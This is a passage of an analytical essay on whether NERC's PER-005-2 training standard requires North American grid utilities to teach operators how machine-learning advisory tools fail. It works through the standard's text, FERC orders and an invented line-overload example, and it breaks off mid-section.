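# Whether NERC's training standard obliges utilities to teach operators how decision-support tools fail

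## The training standard, the operators and the advisory

PER-005-2 is the reliability standard that governs how North American utilities train the people who run the high-voltage grid. It requires a utility to use a "systematic approach" to training, which means analysing the job, building training from that analysis, delivering the training and evaluating it against the analysis. The standard does not name any software or set a syllabus. Since it took effect in 2016, some control rooms have begun to adopt or test advisories, meaning machine-learning software that gives an operator a prediction or recommendation and leaves the action to the operator. Advisories make errors, and it is unclear whether a utility that relies on one must teach its operators how it fails or only how to use it.

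Here, a utility is any organisation on NERC's register that must follow PER-005-2, including independent grid operators that run a grid without owning its lines. A System Operator is a control-centre employee who operates the bulk electric system, or directs its operation, in real time. The United States has about 140 primary and backup transmission control centres, which take in data from hundreds of thousands of substations every few seconds, according to *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024). The main software in a control centre is the energy management system, which gathers the measurements, estimates the state of the grid from them and tests what would happen if a piece of equipment failed. Much of a System Operator's work is acting on the results of that test before a failure happens.

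### Who makes the rules, and which words bind

Section 215 of the Federal Power Act provides the authority to make reliability standards in the United States. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) describes the process in the background to a March 2026 rule. FERC certifies one body to develop mandatory standards, and it certified the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). FERC reviews and approves the standards NERC writes. Once a standard is approved, NERC can enforce it under FERC's oversight, or FERC can enforce it on its own.

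A draft standard goes to an industry ballot, then to NERC's board, then to FERC. *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026) reported that in October 2026 new rules for data centres and other large computing loads had passed the ballot but still needed approval from the board and federal regulators. PER-005-2 followed the same path in 2014. NERC's board adopted it on 6 February, NERC petitioned for approval on 7 March, and FERC approved it on 19 June in its *Order Approving Reliability Standard* (2014).

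Six regional entities, each covering part of the continent, do much of the day-to-day oversight. Each year, NERC and these entities set out the risks that deserve most attention, as in NERC's *2025 ERO Enterprise CMEP Implementation Plan* (2024). A regional entity then weighs those risks for each utility when it plans its oversight for the year. The *2026 CMEP IP Update* from Texas RE, the entity for Texas, reports that the 2026 list includes a new risk concerning operating instructions, which focuses on two standards other than PER-005-2.

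The parts of a published standard do not all have the same force. The requirements, numbered R1, R2 and so on, create the duties. Each has a matching measure (M1, M2), which describes the evidence a utility should be able to produce. NERC's *Operations Personnel Training*, the full text of PER-005-2, then gives several pages of guidelines and a set of rationales. The rationales began as text boxes in the draft, and NERC moved them to the back once its board had approved the standard. White papers and audit worksheets (the forms that list what auditors request and check) are separate documents.

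Only the standard's requirements add duties. The clearest sign is its table of violation levels, which ties every violation to a numbered requirement or one of its parts. For example, a utility can violate part 1.2 by failing to base its training materials on its task list. The table lists no violation for departing from a guideline.

A measure describes proof of something that a requirement already demands, although the measures also use the word "shall". A utility "shall have available for inspection" its task list, its materials and its records. The standard also has a retention rule, under which a utility keeps its evidence for three years or for the time since its last audit, whichever is longer. A utility without records will therefore have trouble showing that it complied. Several measures, however, list types of evidence only as examples. The examples in M3 are supervisor check sheets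 and the results of learning assessments.

The guidelines are still good evidence of what the drafters meant by a "systematic approach", and a utility or an auditor may rely on them where the requirement is vague. But a duty to teach operators about an advisory's errors would have to come from the wording of a requirement.

### What PER-005-2 requires

The standard sorts utilities by function, and one company may perform several. A reliability coordinator oversees the grid across a wide area. A balancing authority matches generation to demand. A transmission operator runs the high-voltage lines from day to day, while a transmission owner may have a local control centre whose staff can act independently. A generator operator is covered only if it has a central dispatch centre whose staff develop instructions for plants. The last column of the table below gives NERC's rating of the risk a violation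 poses to the grid.

| Requirement | Who must comply | Duty | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Reliability coordinators, balancing authorities, transmission operators | Use a systematic approach to train System Operators: list the reliability-related tasks, build materials from the list, deliver the training, evaluate the programme every calendar year | Medium |
| R2 | Transmission owners with independent control-centre staff | The same for those staff | Medium |
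| R3 | All utilities under R1 and R2 | Verify at least once that each person can perform each assigned task, and within six months when a task is new or changed | High |
| R4 | Those under R1 and R2 with certain critical operating limits to protect | Provide emergency training on a simulator or similar technology | Medium |
| R5 | The utilities under R1 | Train support staff on how their work affects the listed tasks | Medium |
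| R6 | Generator operators with central dispatch staff | Train those staff on how their work affects reliable operation | Medium |

R1 matters most for System Operators and their tools. Part 1.1 requires the utility to list its "company-specific Real-time reliability-related tasks" using a documented method, and to review the list each calendar year. A reliability-related task is a task on this list. The rest of R1 depends on the list because the utility must base its training materials on it. R3, which requires a recorded check of each operator known as capability verification, also depends on the list. Because the utility writes the list, it has considerable control over the extent of its own duty.

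PER-005-2 is still the version in force in the United States in December 2026. The formula in NERC's *Reliability Standard PER-005-2* puts its effective date at 1 July 2016, the first day of the first calendar quarter at least 24 months after approval. FERC treated it as current in a later paperwork filing, alongside PER-006-1, a separate standard on specific training. Coyne (2026), in *Standards Update*, lists no training standard among those due to take effect through 2029 or among the drafts out for comment or ballot as of 27 August 2026.

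A successor standard might arrive faster than earlier ones did. *NERC's MSPP Initiative Moves from Recommendation to Implementation* (Mitchell, 2026) explains that NERC's board accepted a plan in February 2026 to set priorities twice a year and shorten balloting. The rule changes to carry it out went to a ballot in October. The plan affects how quickly standards are drafted and leaves the training duty unchanged.

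Canadian provinces adopt standards on their own timetables. British Columbia brought most of PER-005-2 into effect in October 2016, and its utilities commission enforces it. The standard has been in effect in New Brunswick since January 2017, according to the 2026 list in the New Brunswick Energy and Utilities Board's *Reliability Standards*. Alberta has written its own variant, which takes effect in July 2029, according to AESO's *Operations Personnel Training*.

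### The five steps of a systematic approach

Training designers usually describe a systematic approach in five steps, known by their initials as ADDIE: analysis, design, development, implementation and evaluation. The guidelines to PER-005-2 trace ADDIE to Florida State University in 1975 and cite it alongside three US Department of Energy handbooks, one of which covers alternative methods. So a utility may choose a different systematic approach.

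In those guidelines, NERC gives the example of a task in which a line or other element has exceeded its operating limit and the operator must apply the correct procedure to bring the loading back within normal limits.

1. In the analysis step the utility breaks the task down. What does the operator have to know, and be able to do, to bring the loading back? Which of those things do new staff lack?
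2. In the design step it turns the gaps into learning objectives. A learning objective states what a trainee must be able to do, under what conditions and to what standard, for example "given an overload on the simulator, restore loading to within limits in the time the procedure allows".
3. Development produces the lessons, exercises and tests that serve those objectives.
4. Implementation is the delivery of the training to the operators.
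5. Evaluation checks whether it worked. If operators still fumble the procedure, the utility goes back and changes the materials, or the analysis.

R1 roughly follows this order. The task list in part 1.1 belongs to analysis, part 1.2 covers design and development, part 1.3 delivery and part 1.4 the yearly evaluation. But no numbered part covers the detailed analysis, in which someone writes out the knowledge and skill behind each task. If R1 requires that step, it does so through the words "systematic approach". An advisory's errors would have to be written down at this step to enter the training programme, because a weakness missing from the analysis gets no objective, lesson or test.

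### Advisories in control rooms, 2025 and 2026

The most developed case on record is at the California Independent System Operator, which runs most of California's grid and is also reliability coordinator for much of the western United States. It uses AI Genie, software from the vendor OATI. California ISO's *2025 Year in Review* describes the project as a pilot for handling planned maintenance requests. An OATI executive, Khuhro, says in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* that the software was in production by mid-2026. A vendor has reason to describe its product favorably, but the account is specific. It says California ISO receives more than 500 generation outage requests and 200 transmission outage requests a day, and has about 3,000 outages active at any time. Each night the software processes more than 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes and flags anomalies for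 human reviewers, who see the evidence and make the final decision. One of its agents monitors critical outages and raises alerts as conditions change.

Most AI Genie users review outages ahead of time, so many of them probably count as support staff under R5 and fall outside R1. The exception is a display of capacity margins (how much spare generation each balancing area has), which Khuhro describes as live and used by the reliability coordinator's operators. California ISO is also in the early stages of exploring machine-learning forecasts of those margins, with older methods as a benchmark.

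ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes machine-learning forecasts that the Texas grid operator has deployed. They predict how much charge the state's batteries hold and how much power its large flexible loads will draw, both of which are hard to predict. The forecasts refresh every hour and look two hours, a day and a week ahead. The main forecast is an average over seven models, and a further model is used for some extreme weather. A tool for finding errors in market prices was still in development. ERCOT lists real-time decision support, in which a language model would read grid data and suggest actions in an emergency, only as a potential use.

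aLLarMa, a language-model tool that sorts control-room alarms by urgency and answers plain-English questions about them, is further from daily use. The Electric Power Research Institute, the industry's research body, had opened it for anyone to test by April 2026 (EPRI, 2026). The National Laboratory of the Rockies, formerly the National Renewable Energy Laboratory, has two research tools, eGridGPT and SEA-IT, which come closest to telling an operator what to do. Kroposki's December 2025 slides, *Generative AI for Grid Operations*, show SEA-IT responding to a burst of alarms by proposing actions that the operator accepts or declines, such as rerunning the power-flow calculation or redispatching generation because frequency is falling. SEA-IT remains a research tool, and Choi's later slides, *Control Room of the Future*, show it running on local computers with federal funding.

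The tools in production forecast, sort and flag. Neither the California nor the Texas account describes a production tool that recommends a redispatch to a System Operator during an overload. Prototypes point towards that use, and the training question is most pressing there, though a forecast can mislead an operator just as well as a recommendation can.

Developers openly discuss how these tools fail. At the industry panel that Khuhro reports, the speaker from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory warned that stale data leads to invalid answers and potentially to cascading failures. An audience member asked how to test for cases where a model misses a critical event. The answer included benchmarking against classical methods and keeping people in the loop so that a missed signal has "a second line of defense". The System Operator is that second line, but can only fill the role by noticing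 that something is missing.

### An overload that the advisory misses

The following example is invented. Three transmission lines, A, B and C, carry power into the same area. Line A has a limit of 1,000 megavolt-amperes (MVA, a measure of electrical loading). A System Operator at a transmission operator must keep line A within that limit even if the parallel line B suddenly fails. The control room has an advisory that predicts the loading on line A after such a failure and recommends action when the prediction is too high.

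Line C goes out of service for repair, but somebody logs the outage only after the advisory has taken in its data. The advisory therefore treats line C as still available. It predicts 940 MVA on line A after the loss of line B, and recommends no action. The true figure is 1,060 MVA.

A simplified sum shows where the difference comes from. When line B fails, its power moves to the lines that remain, and some share of it lands on line A:

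loading on A afterwards = present loading on A + (share × present loading on B)

Suppose A now carries 640 MVA and B carries 600. With line C in service, losing B would shift half of its power to A, for a total of 640 + 0.5 × 600 = 940. With C out, fewer paths remain and the share rises to 0.7, for a total of 640 + 0.7 × 600 = 1,060. A machine-learning model can estimate the answer from past cases without doing this sum, but wrong information about which lines are in service misleads it in the same way. The present loadings are correct in both versions, so an operator who compares the advisory's readings for A and B with the meters will find no discrepancy.

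A failure mode is a distinct way in which a tool can go wrong. Here, the failure mode is stale input, which causes a silent error, a wrong output that the tool presents as normal, without warning. The advisory shows a plausible 60 MVA under the limit when the true value is 60 MVA over it. If the advisory had crashed or left the field blank, the operator would have known to look elsewhere.

Suppose the utility has given its operators tool operation training, which teaches them to open, read and respond to a tool that is working as intended. The operator opens the display, reads 940, compares it with 1,000, sees no recommendation and moves on. Each step is correct, but the grid is one failure away from an overload. If line B stays in service that day, perhaps nobody will ever find out.

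Failure-recognition training would also teach operators how to notice that a tool's output is wrong or missing, and what to do then. In this case, the operator might learn to compare the list of outages behind the prediction with the current outage log and, if line C appears in only one of them, to rerun the test in the energy management system with line C out. This may take no more than a minute, but an operator seems unlikely to learn it from a lesson on how to read the display.

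### The argument for a duty

The case that PER-005-2 obliges the utility to teach that habit rests on three premises.

1. A systematic approach must train for whatever knowledge and skill a listed task needs.
2. Using the advisory is part of a listed task.
3. Doing that task acceptably takes an ability to recognise the advisory's errors that tool operation training does not give.

Therefore the utility must teach that ability.

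The conclusion follows if all three premises are true, so a utility that disagrees has to deny at least one of them, and each denial leads to a different dispute.

A utility might argue that a systematic approach requires less than premise 1 supposes. R1 requires a list, materials, delivery and a yearly evaluation, and the utility could say that it has all four and may decide for itself what the lessons cover. The sentence in PER-005-2 that most directly supports the premise, about determining "the skills and knowledge needed" for each task, is in the guidelines, where it creates no duty by itself. So the premise depends on how much the words "systematic approach" in the requirement imply on their own.

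Premise 2 depends on the utility's own task list. In the invented case, the entry might read "keep line A within its limit for the loss of line B", with no mention of software. The utility can then call the advisory a convenience, one source among several that the operator is free to ignore. How convincing that is depends on what operators do on shift and whether they still use the other sources.

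The dispute over premise 3 is more about people and tools than about legal text. A competent System Operator may already distrust any single number and check the outage log by habit, in which case the existing training is enough and the advisory calls for nothing new. But a tool that is nearly always right may weaken that habit. The answer also depends on what "acceptably" means. The operator who read 940 and moved on met the standard of performance if it is to respond correctly to what the display shows, but not if it is to keep line A within 1,000 MVA after the loss of line B.

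Even if the argument succeeds, it would oblige a utility to teach only the error recognition that the listed task demands, not how a neural network works or every conceivable failure mode. A utility may have excellent reasons to teach the weaknesses of its software whether or not a standard obliges it to. But if the duty exists, a regional entity could find that a utility violated R1 by not teaching them, even if no line had overloaded.

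## What a "systematic approach" binds a utility to do

Premise 1, that a systematic approach must include training for whatever a listed task needs, depends on what "systematic approach" means. R1 does not define the phrase, and it can be read in two ways.

On the method reading, "systematic approach" prescribes only a way of working. A utility must complete the four parts of R1, but it may decide what the lessons cover. On the content reading, following the method also determines much of what the lessons cover, because the utility has to teach any skill that a task needs and operators lack.

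The two readings often give the same answer. In the invented example, the advisory missed the outage of line C and so underestimated the loading on line A. If the utility's training staff write in their analysis that operators need to check the advisory's list of outages, but then leave the check out of the programme, the utility has failed to follow its own method and probably violates R1 on either reading. If the staff instead find, on good evidence, that operators already make the check, neither reading requires a lesson on it.

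The two readings give different results when the training staff never consider the advisory's errors. On the method reading, the utility has met R1 by doing an analysis. On the content reading, the training falls short even if the records are in order, because the analysis missed a skill that the task needed.

### The four determinations

In the guidelines to PER-005-2, NERC lists four things that "any systematic approach to training will determine":

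1. the skills and knowledge that operators need to perform the listed tasks
2. what training they need to achieve those skills and that knowledge
3. whether the learner can perform the task acceptably, in training or on the job
4. whether the training is effective, with adjustments as necessary

The content reading depends mainly on the determination about skills and knowledge, because that determination starts from the task. For line A, the training staff would have to ask what an operator must know to keep the line within its limit. In a control room that relies on an advisory, an honest answer would probably include when to doubt the advisory. The next determination can be answered "none", since an operator who already has a skill needs no training in it.

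NERC also explains that a utility should define acceptable performance by a measurable or observable standard, such as how quickly or accurately the operator must do the task. In NERC's overload example, the measure is whether the loading returns to within normal limits. So a task requires the skills that produce the right result on the grid, and being able to use the software may not be enough.

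It would be strange for a training programme to identify a missing skill and do nothing about it, even if to "determine" a need is not to meet it. A utility could better object that NERC does not say how finely to divide up the skills. Both "monitor line loading with the available tools" and "compare the outages behind the advisory's prediction with the outage log" describe skills, but only the second, narrower description leads to training in recognising failures. A utility that stopped at the first could still say it had made all four determinations.

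### How far guidance can define a binding phrase

The guidelines create no duties, but they can help interpret the term "systematic approach" in R1 without adding a requirement. NERC worded the list as a description of what any systematic approach does, not as advice on good practice. If that description is right, a utility that never works out what skills its tasks need is not using a systematic approach, and so violates R1 itself.

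The table of violation levels suggests that a "systematic approach" means more than parts 1.1 to 1.4 of R1. NERC lists failing to use a systematic approach as a separate violation from having no task list, basing the materials on something other than that list, or skipping the delivery or the evaluation. If the four parts were the whole definition, that entry would add little. This isn't conclusive, since drafters sometimes repeat themselves, and a utility could argue that the four parts are the whole definition because R1 tells it to use a systematic approach "as follows" and then lists them.

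The phrase is also in lower case, whereas NERC capitalises terms defined in its glossary. The ISO/RTO Council, which represents independent grid operators, supported the lower case in 2010 because it gave utilities flexibility in how they complied. This makes it harder to treat any single list, including NERC's own, as the definition.

FERC's view of "systematic approach" should count for more than the guidelines, because FERC approves the standards and can enforce them. It explained that view most fully in 2010, at the end of a process that began with a blackout.

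### The blackout recommendation and Order 693

On 14 August 2003, a blackout cut power to an area of about 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario. The two national governments set up the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, which published its final report, *August 14th Blackout*, in April 2004. Part B of the report's Recommendation 19 urged NERC to require training for grid operators, IT support staff and their supervisors to "recognize and respond to abnormal automation system activity".

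The task force's investigators visited control rooms and saw a growing reliance on automated systems. These systems greatly improved efficiency, but their failure could cause or contribute to a blackout. The report gave two examples from the day of the blackout: alarms failed at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, and the state estimator was deactivated at MISO, the Midwest's grid operator. The state estimator is part of the energy management system. The report added in a note that people in the industry often did not recognise this reliance or the risk of depending too much on these systems. The task force wanted periodic exercises to reinforce the training.

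This is very close to failure-recognition training, but both examples concern software that stopped working. It is harder to notice when an advisory tool keeps running but gives a plausible wrong number, and it is a stretch to say the task force had that in mind. The two kinds of failure overlap more than they first appear to, though, because a failed alarm system can look much like one with nothing to report.

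The recommendation then became part of a larger project. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the Implementation of the Task Force Recommendations* (2006) records, under part B, that NERC had launched an operator training initiative, with standards for training programmes. The task force would count part B as implemented once those standards and programmes existed, whether or not they covered automation failures.

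The same report describes the training standard that NERC then planned. A utility would identify the desired performance for each reliability-related task, measure how far actual performance differed from it, and use the difference to decide what training operators needed. This is almost a statement of the content reading, but PER-005-2 contains no such passage. Perhaps the drafters thought "systematic approach" already covered it, or perhaps they wanted a looser requirement.

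FERC took up training in Order 693, which it issued in March 2007 to approve the first 83 mandatory standards. It approved the existing training standard, PER-002-0, and told NERC to improve it. The instructions appear again in FERC's *System Personnel Training Reliability Standards* (2010), the later rule known as Order 742. NERC had to:

- identify what training should achieve for each job function
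- tailor programmes to each function, with consideration of individual needs
- extend the standard to more kinds of staff
- use a systematic approach in developing new programmes
- include simulators for utilities that control a significant share of load and generation

None of these instructions mentions tools that fail. Order 693 came closest in a separate passage, quoted in NERC's *PER-005 Standards White Paper* (2013), about the people who support energy management systems. FERC described their job as keeping applications such as the state estimator and alarm processing available, supplied with current data and able to produce usable results. So in 2007 FERC had already noticed that stale data could make control-room software unreliable, as happens in the line A example. But it treated this as a matter for support staff, whose effect on reliability it found less clear than that of other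 staff, and it asked NERC only to consider whether to include them.

### What FERC read into the phrase in 2010

NERC answered most of Order 693 with PER-005-1, the first version of the present standard. PER-005-1 replaced one older standard and part of another, but left out several duties that they had spelled out. Before approving it, FERC asked whether three of those duties would still apply, and in Order 742 it concluded that all three would.

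FERC said that a systematic approach requires a utility to have competent training staff. Several commenters, including the ISO/RTO Council, had argued that it did not, but FERC found the duty "inherent in any systematic approach to training" and therefore an enforceable part of R1. It took a similar view of continual training, saying that any systematic approach would include it to refresh operators' knowledge and cover new tasks.

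The remaining duty required a reliability coordinator's operators to have a comprehensive understanding of the area they oversee. Three commenters warned that this would be hard to enforce because PER-005-1 did not state it. FERC accepted NERC's explanation that the duty was still "adequately captured and enforceable". This is the best evidence in the history for the content reading, because understanding an area is something operators learn, whereas hiring good trainers and repeating courses are features of a programme.

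FERC found these three duties in the phrase "systematic approach" while checking that nothing was lost when the older standards, which had explicitly required all three, were retired. It did not ask about training on automation failures, and it would not necessarily find every useful subject in the phrase.

FERC also said that a training plan should address the gaps between the skills a task needs and the operator's competency to carry it out. That comes close to premise 1, though FERC wrote "should" and was answering a narrower question about what it meant by the individual needs of each operator.

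Other parts of Order 742 support the method reading. Baltimore Gas and Electric asked FERC to make the Department of Energy's training handbook mandatory industry-wide. FERC declined, although it called the handbook a particularly good model. Wisconsin Electric worried that FERC's remarks about what a systematic approach would assess, such as experience and medical requirements, would become a "de facto compliance checklist", and it asked FERC to approve the standard without requirements that its text did not state. FERC replied that no particular method was mandatory, but confirmed that training materials had to take account of individual needs. FERC also wrote that each utility determines the specific training, based on the tasks its own operators perform.

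These passages are consistent if the utility chooses the lessons but must base its choice on what the tasks require. FERC's general description of a systematic approach supports this reading. It describes a method that makes training "directly related to the needs of the position in question" and that includes deciding what a programme should contain.

FERC (2010) still quoted part B of the blackout recommendation in the background to a paperwork filing for Order 742. In the order itself, FERC called the new standards a step towards fixing another problem from the blackout, the lack of adequate training for emergencies. It did not say whether PER-005-1 also dealt with abnormal automation.

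### What changed in 2014

FERC approved PER-005-2 mainly because it covered more people, including some staff of transmission owners and generator operators. In its order, FERC said little about what any of them should learn.

Two changes of wording could help a utility that favours the method reading. Part 1.2 of the first version required "learning objectives and training materials", while the second version requires only training materials. The purpose statement used to be about making sure that operators were competent to perform their tasks, and is now about making sure that staff receive training through a systematic approach. But FERC's order discusses neither change, and NERC presented its edits in general as clarifying the standard and removing redundancy. It would be odd for NERC to abandon the link between tasks and skills without comment, especially as its new guidelines restate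 it.

#### The 32 hours

The first version of the standard required at least 32 hours of emergency training for each operator every 12 months. NERC removed the minimum, arguing that a fixed number of hours, regardless of a utility's characteristics or the risk it posed, was unnecessary and inconsistent with a systematic approach. In its white paper, NERC also called the requirement redundant and "unnecessarily prescriptive". FERC recorded the argument in its 2014 order and approved the standard, but did not discuss the hours in its own findings.

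NERC's removal of the minimum number of training hours supports the method reading less than it first appears to. NERC removed the minimum because such decisions belonged to utilities, but it expected their analysis to serve the same purpose. In the rationale that accompanies PER-005-2, NERC wrote that a utility would identify the appropriate number of hours in the analysis phase of its systematic approach.

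That argument only works if a utility must act on its analysis. Suppose the analysis shows that operators need 40 hours of training and the utility gives them 10. If R1 allowed that, removing the minimum would have left a gap in the standard, and NERC's assurance would have meant little. The same reasoning applies to a skill that the analysis shows operators lack. Still, the change concerned the amount of training, not its subject, so it is indirect evidence for either side.

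#### The staff who support energy management systems

NERC also had to decide whether the standard should cover the people who keep energy management systems working, a question left over from Order 693. It checked its database of grid events, which, according to the white paper, held more than 260 events dating back to October 2010. Analysts had assigned causes to 208. A search of those for human error or inadequate training produced 44 candidates, but closer examination showed that one or the other had contributed to only 10. Six of the 10 involved the loss of an energy management system or of the system that gathers its measurements, and training was the problem in two of those six.

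NERC left the support staff out based on that evidence. Its event analysts said these staff should receive training, but that the evidence did not support requiring it under PER-005. FERC found that NERC had considered the question adequately, but noted that the evidence ended in May 2013 and told NERC to reassess if later event analyses did not support the exclusion. As of 2026, PER-005-2 still does not cover these staff.

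This decision was about the people who maintain the software. The standard covered System Operators, who use it, throughout. A utility might cite the decision as proof that regulators considered software failure and rejected training as the answer, but I think that reads too much into it. If anything, operators' ability to notice a bad result matters more when the standard requires no training for the people who are supposed to prevent one.

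The review was also unlikely to find silent errors, because it counted only events that somebody had traced to a cause. In the line A example, line B stays in service, no overload occurs and there is nothing to enter in the database. Two events out of 208 is a reasonable basis for saying that poorly trained support staff rarely caused trouble between 2010 and 2013, but it is almost no evidence of how often operators accept a plausible wrong answer, least of all from advisories that control rooms had not yet adopted.

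### Which reading has the better case

A supporter of the method reading can argue from fair notice that a utility facing penalties should be able to find its duties in the text. R1 names no skill, subject or tool. NERC was specific when it wanted to be, as with the simulation technology in R4, and training on protection systems was addressed in a separate proceeding, in Order 847. The drafting history also shows repeated deference to utilities. In the white paper, NERC said that it had drafted the new version for maximum flexibility and that each utility could determine the appropriate training, and level of training, for each employee. NERC also instructs auditors not to require any particular training model.

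In comments that FERC summarised in the 2014 order, PJM, which runs the grid in much of the mid-Atlantic, called PER-005-2 unnecessary and potentially ineffective. It preferred accreditation, in which an outside body would judge the training programme and its controls. PJM said the standard instead emphasised individuals' records, "individual pieces of training content" and "other administrative documentation". If that is right, a utility can satisfy PER-005-2 with complete records even if its training programme is mediocre, and the method reading describes the duty in practice.

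But PJM was criticising the standard's emphasis, which concerns how well the rule works. A rule can require more than it takes to satisfy it on paper. PJM also called the standard prescriptive, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it does not regulate training content. FERC replied that a utility could use an accredited programme if it met every requirement of PER-005-2, and that a fundamentally different approach would need a new or revised standard. FERC did not say whether PJM was right about the paperwork.

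The argument for the content reading is that the method is pointless without it. A utility analyses a job to find out what to teach. If it could ignore the result, or analyse the job so loosely that nothing awkward came up, a "systematic approach" would require little more than record-keeping. FERC has already treated the phrase as covering more than the four listed parts, at least on paper, by declaring three unstated duties enforceable. NERC also relied on the analysis to justify removing the 32 hours.

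The content reading is stronger for training needs a utility has found than for those it missed, because Order 742 also leaves the specific training to the utility and no order in this history specifies how thorough an analysis has to be. The 2014 order offers a possible model. Grid operators asked FERC to confirm that they could decide which employees counted as support staff, and FERC agreed that they should use "reasonable discretion" within the terms of the definition. If the same approach applied to the analysis, a utility could defensibly judge that its operators needed no training on an advisory's errors, even if others disagreed, but it would have more trouble defending an analysis that overlooked an obvious need.

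Premise 1 therefore holds with a qualification. A utility must train its operators in the knowledge and skill that a reasonable analysis of a listed task would show they lack. The blackout recommendation does not remove this qualification, because its own wording never became a requirement, but it does make it harder for a utility to say that nobody could have foreseen the need. Whether a reasonable analysis of keeping line A within its limit would consider the advisory depends on how far the advisory has become part of that task.

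## When using an advisory becomes part of a listed task

Premise 2, that using the advisory is part of a listed task, depends on the analysis behind the task list and on what operators do on shift.

### How a utility builds its list

Part 1.1 of PER-005-2 lets a utility choose how to compile its task list. It could survey its operators, hold a workshop with experienced staff or work through its procedures one by one. The utility must review the list each calendar year and update it only "if necessary". A utility that reviews its list in January and introduces an advisory in March could therefore put off the next review until December of the following year, 21 months after the advisory was introduced.

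The US Department of Energy wrote the three handbooks cited in the guidelines mainly for its nuclear facilities. Two of them, *Training Program Handbook* (1994) and *Alternative Systematic Approaches to Training* (1995), explain how to break a job down into a list of tasks. The department cancelled the third, *Table-Top Needs Analysis* (1997), in February 2016, a few months before PER-005-2 took effect. According to its foreword, the 1994 handbook contains no requirements.

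The 1994 handbook calls building the list job analysis. Analysts read the procedures, equipment manuals and incident reports, watch people do the job and talk to experts. They divide the job into duty areas and each duty area into tasks. For a reactor operator, one duty area is the emergency core cooling system, and one of its tasks is starting the cooling pump. Experienced staff then check that the list is complete and describes each task accurately. They also rate each task for importance, difficulty and frequency, which helps the analysts decide which tasks need formal training.

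The 1995 handbook defines a task as a "well-defined unit of work having an identifiable beginning and end", which explains why the list consists of tasks and not tools. An operator starts dealing with a threatened overload when the predicted loading exceeds the limit, and finishes when the loading is back within the limit. The software has no such beginning and end, and a utility can replace it without changing what the operator has to achieve.

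A task list may still name tools. The sample questionnaire in the 1994 handbook has entries such as "Operate Vibration Detection System" and "Monitor assay spectrometer". A utility that put "operate the advisory" on its list would have conceded premise 2. But part 1.1 does not require such an entry, so the harder question is whether using an advisory can be part of a task whose entry does not mention it.

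### What the analysis records

Analysts consider tools at the next stage, task analysis. The U.S. Department of Energy instructs them to examine each task selected for training and determine the "knowledge, skills, and abilities required for satisfactory accomplishment of the task". They record the starting conditions, the standard for acceptable performance, the steps, and the knowledge and skill needed for each step. The department's sample form also has a space for tools and equipment.

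The table below applies this format to the invented overload on line A. In this version, the operator takes the predicted loading from the advisory instead of from the energy management system.

| Step | Without the advisory | With the advisory | What the operator must now know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the loading on line A if line B fails | Read the test result in the energy management system | Read the advisory's prediction | Which outages the prediction assumes, and how old its data are |
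| Compare the loading with the limit | Compare it with 1,000 MVA | Same | Nothing new |
| Choose a remedy | Follow the procedure | Consider the advisory's recommendation as well | When the procedure takes priority |
| Check that the remedy will work | Rerun the test | Read the updated prediction | That the update may repeat the original error |

The task list entry could stay the same even though three of the four steps have changed. An analyst who filled in the form honestly would have to record the advisory as a tool, but might not complete the last column.

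### Errors and abnormal conditions

Neither handbook tells the analyst to go through the tools and ask how each one fails. Both come close in other places.

The 1995 handbook lists procedures for emergencies, abnormal conditions and alarms among the documents to review when building the task list. In the 1994 handbook, a learning objective's conditions can include the state of the equipment and an abnormal situation. These instructions mostly concern problems in the plant, and an analyst could follow them without considering a faulty reading.

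An optional step in the 1994 handbook goes further. The department suggests fill-in-the-blank objectives, partly to supplement the task analysis, so that training will "span the range of knowledge required under both routine and abnormal conditions". One example is to recognise the failure modes of each of a system's chemistry monitors. Others are to list the factors that can affect an analysis's results and to identify the conditions that verify an alarm. A chemistry monitor is more like an advisory than a pump is, because staff get a reading from it and decide what to do about it.

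The 1995 handbook has a similar template, in which trainees state the limitations of each system or component and explain the effects of its failure. The U.S. Department of Energy warns that unless experts check which items apply, the result can become "know everything about everything". It also expects the effort to match the complexity and risk of the work, and reserves detailed task analysis for cases where simpler techniques are not enough.

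This is weak support for a duty, because the clearest passage is an optional step in a non-binding handbook. It is better evidence of what a reasonable analysis would consider. Instrument failure was already a normal subject for technical training in 1994, and a utility's analysts would have seen the question if they used the template. Grading effort by risk also helps distinguish between advisories, since a missed overload does far more harm than a badly drafted report.

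### What the advisory contributes

An advisory can run alongside a task without changing it. Suppose the operator still runs the test in the energy management system and acts on the result, while the advisory displays a second figure. If the procedure doesn't mention the advisory and the operator could do every step without it, the utility can fairly call it a convenience, and premise 2 fails. The operator still needs to know which figure to act on when the system gives 1,060 MVA and the advisory gives 940, but one sentence in the procedure could settle that.

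This arrangement may not last if the advisory is quicker than the test and almost always matches its results. Operators may start to look at the advisory first and open the test results only when it warns them. The procedure and the task list would remain the same, but operators would depend on the advisory to find overloads. Whether the utility notices this change depends partly on how it does its analysis. One technique in the 1995 handbook is to derive the knowledge and skills from the written procedures, which would miss a habit that no procedure mentions. Watching operators at work, as the 1994 handbook recommends, would probably reveal it.

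Premise 2 is much stronger when the advisory replaces an analytic step. In the table, the operator cannot do the task without a figure for the loading after the loss of line B, and the advisory supplies it. Partial replacement can be enough. For example, an advisory might screen 3,000 possible equipment failures and pass the 50 it ranks worst to the energy management system for a full test. The operator still reads results from the older software, but if the advisory leaves out the loss of line B, the operator never sees a result for it. Choosing which failures to test was already part of the task, and it remains so when the advisory does the choosing.

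If an advisory only drafts reports, whether using it is part of a listed task depends on the report. Summarizing last week's alarms for management is not real-time work or part of controlling the grid, so an error in the summary doesn't affect a listed task. A handover note for the next shift is harder to classify. If the draft leaves out the outage on line C, the incoming operator may start work thinking the line is in service. A utility that lists shift handover as a reliability-related task would have trouble arguing that the drafting software is not part of that task, even though the software makes no predictions or recommendations.

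These cases suggest that using the advisory is part of a listed task if an operator normally relies on its output to complete a step of that task. This can be true even if the operator is free to ignore the advisory, as in the line A example.

### Forecasts and support staff

Many forecasts go first to planners. Suppose an outage planner uses a machine-learning demand forecast to decide whether line C can come out of service tomorrow. The forecast is too low, the planner approves the outage, and the next afternoon a System Operator finds line A much closer to its limit than the planner expected.

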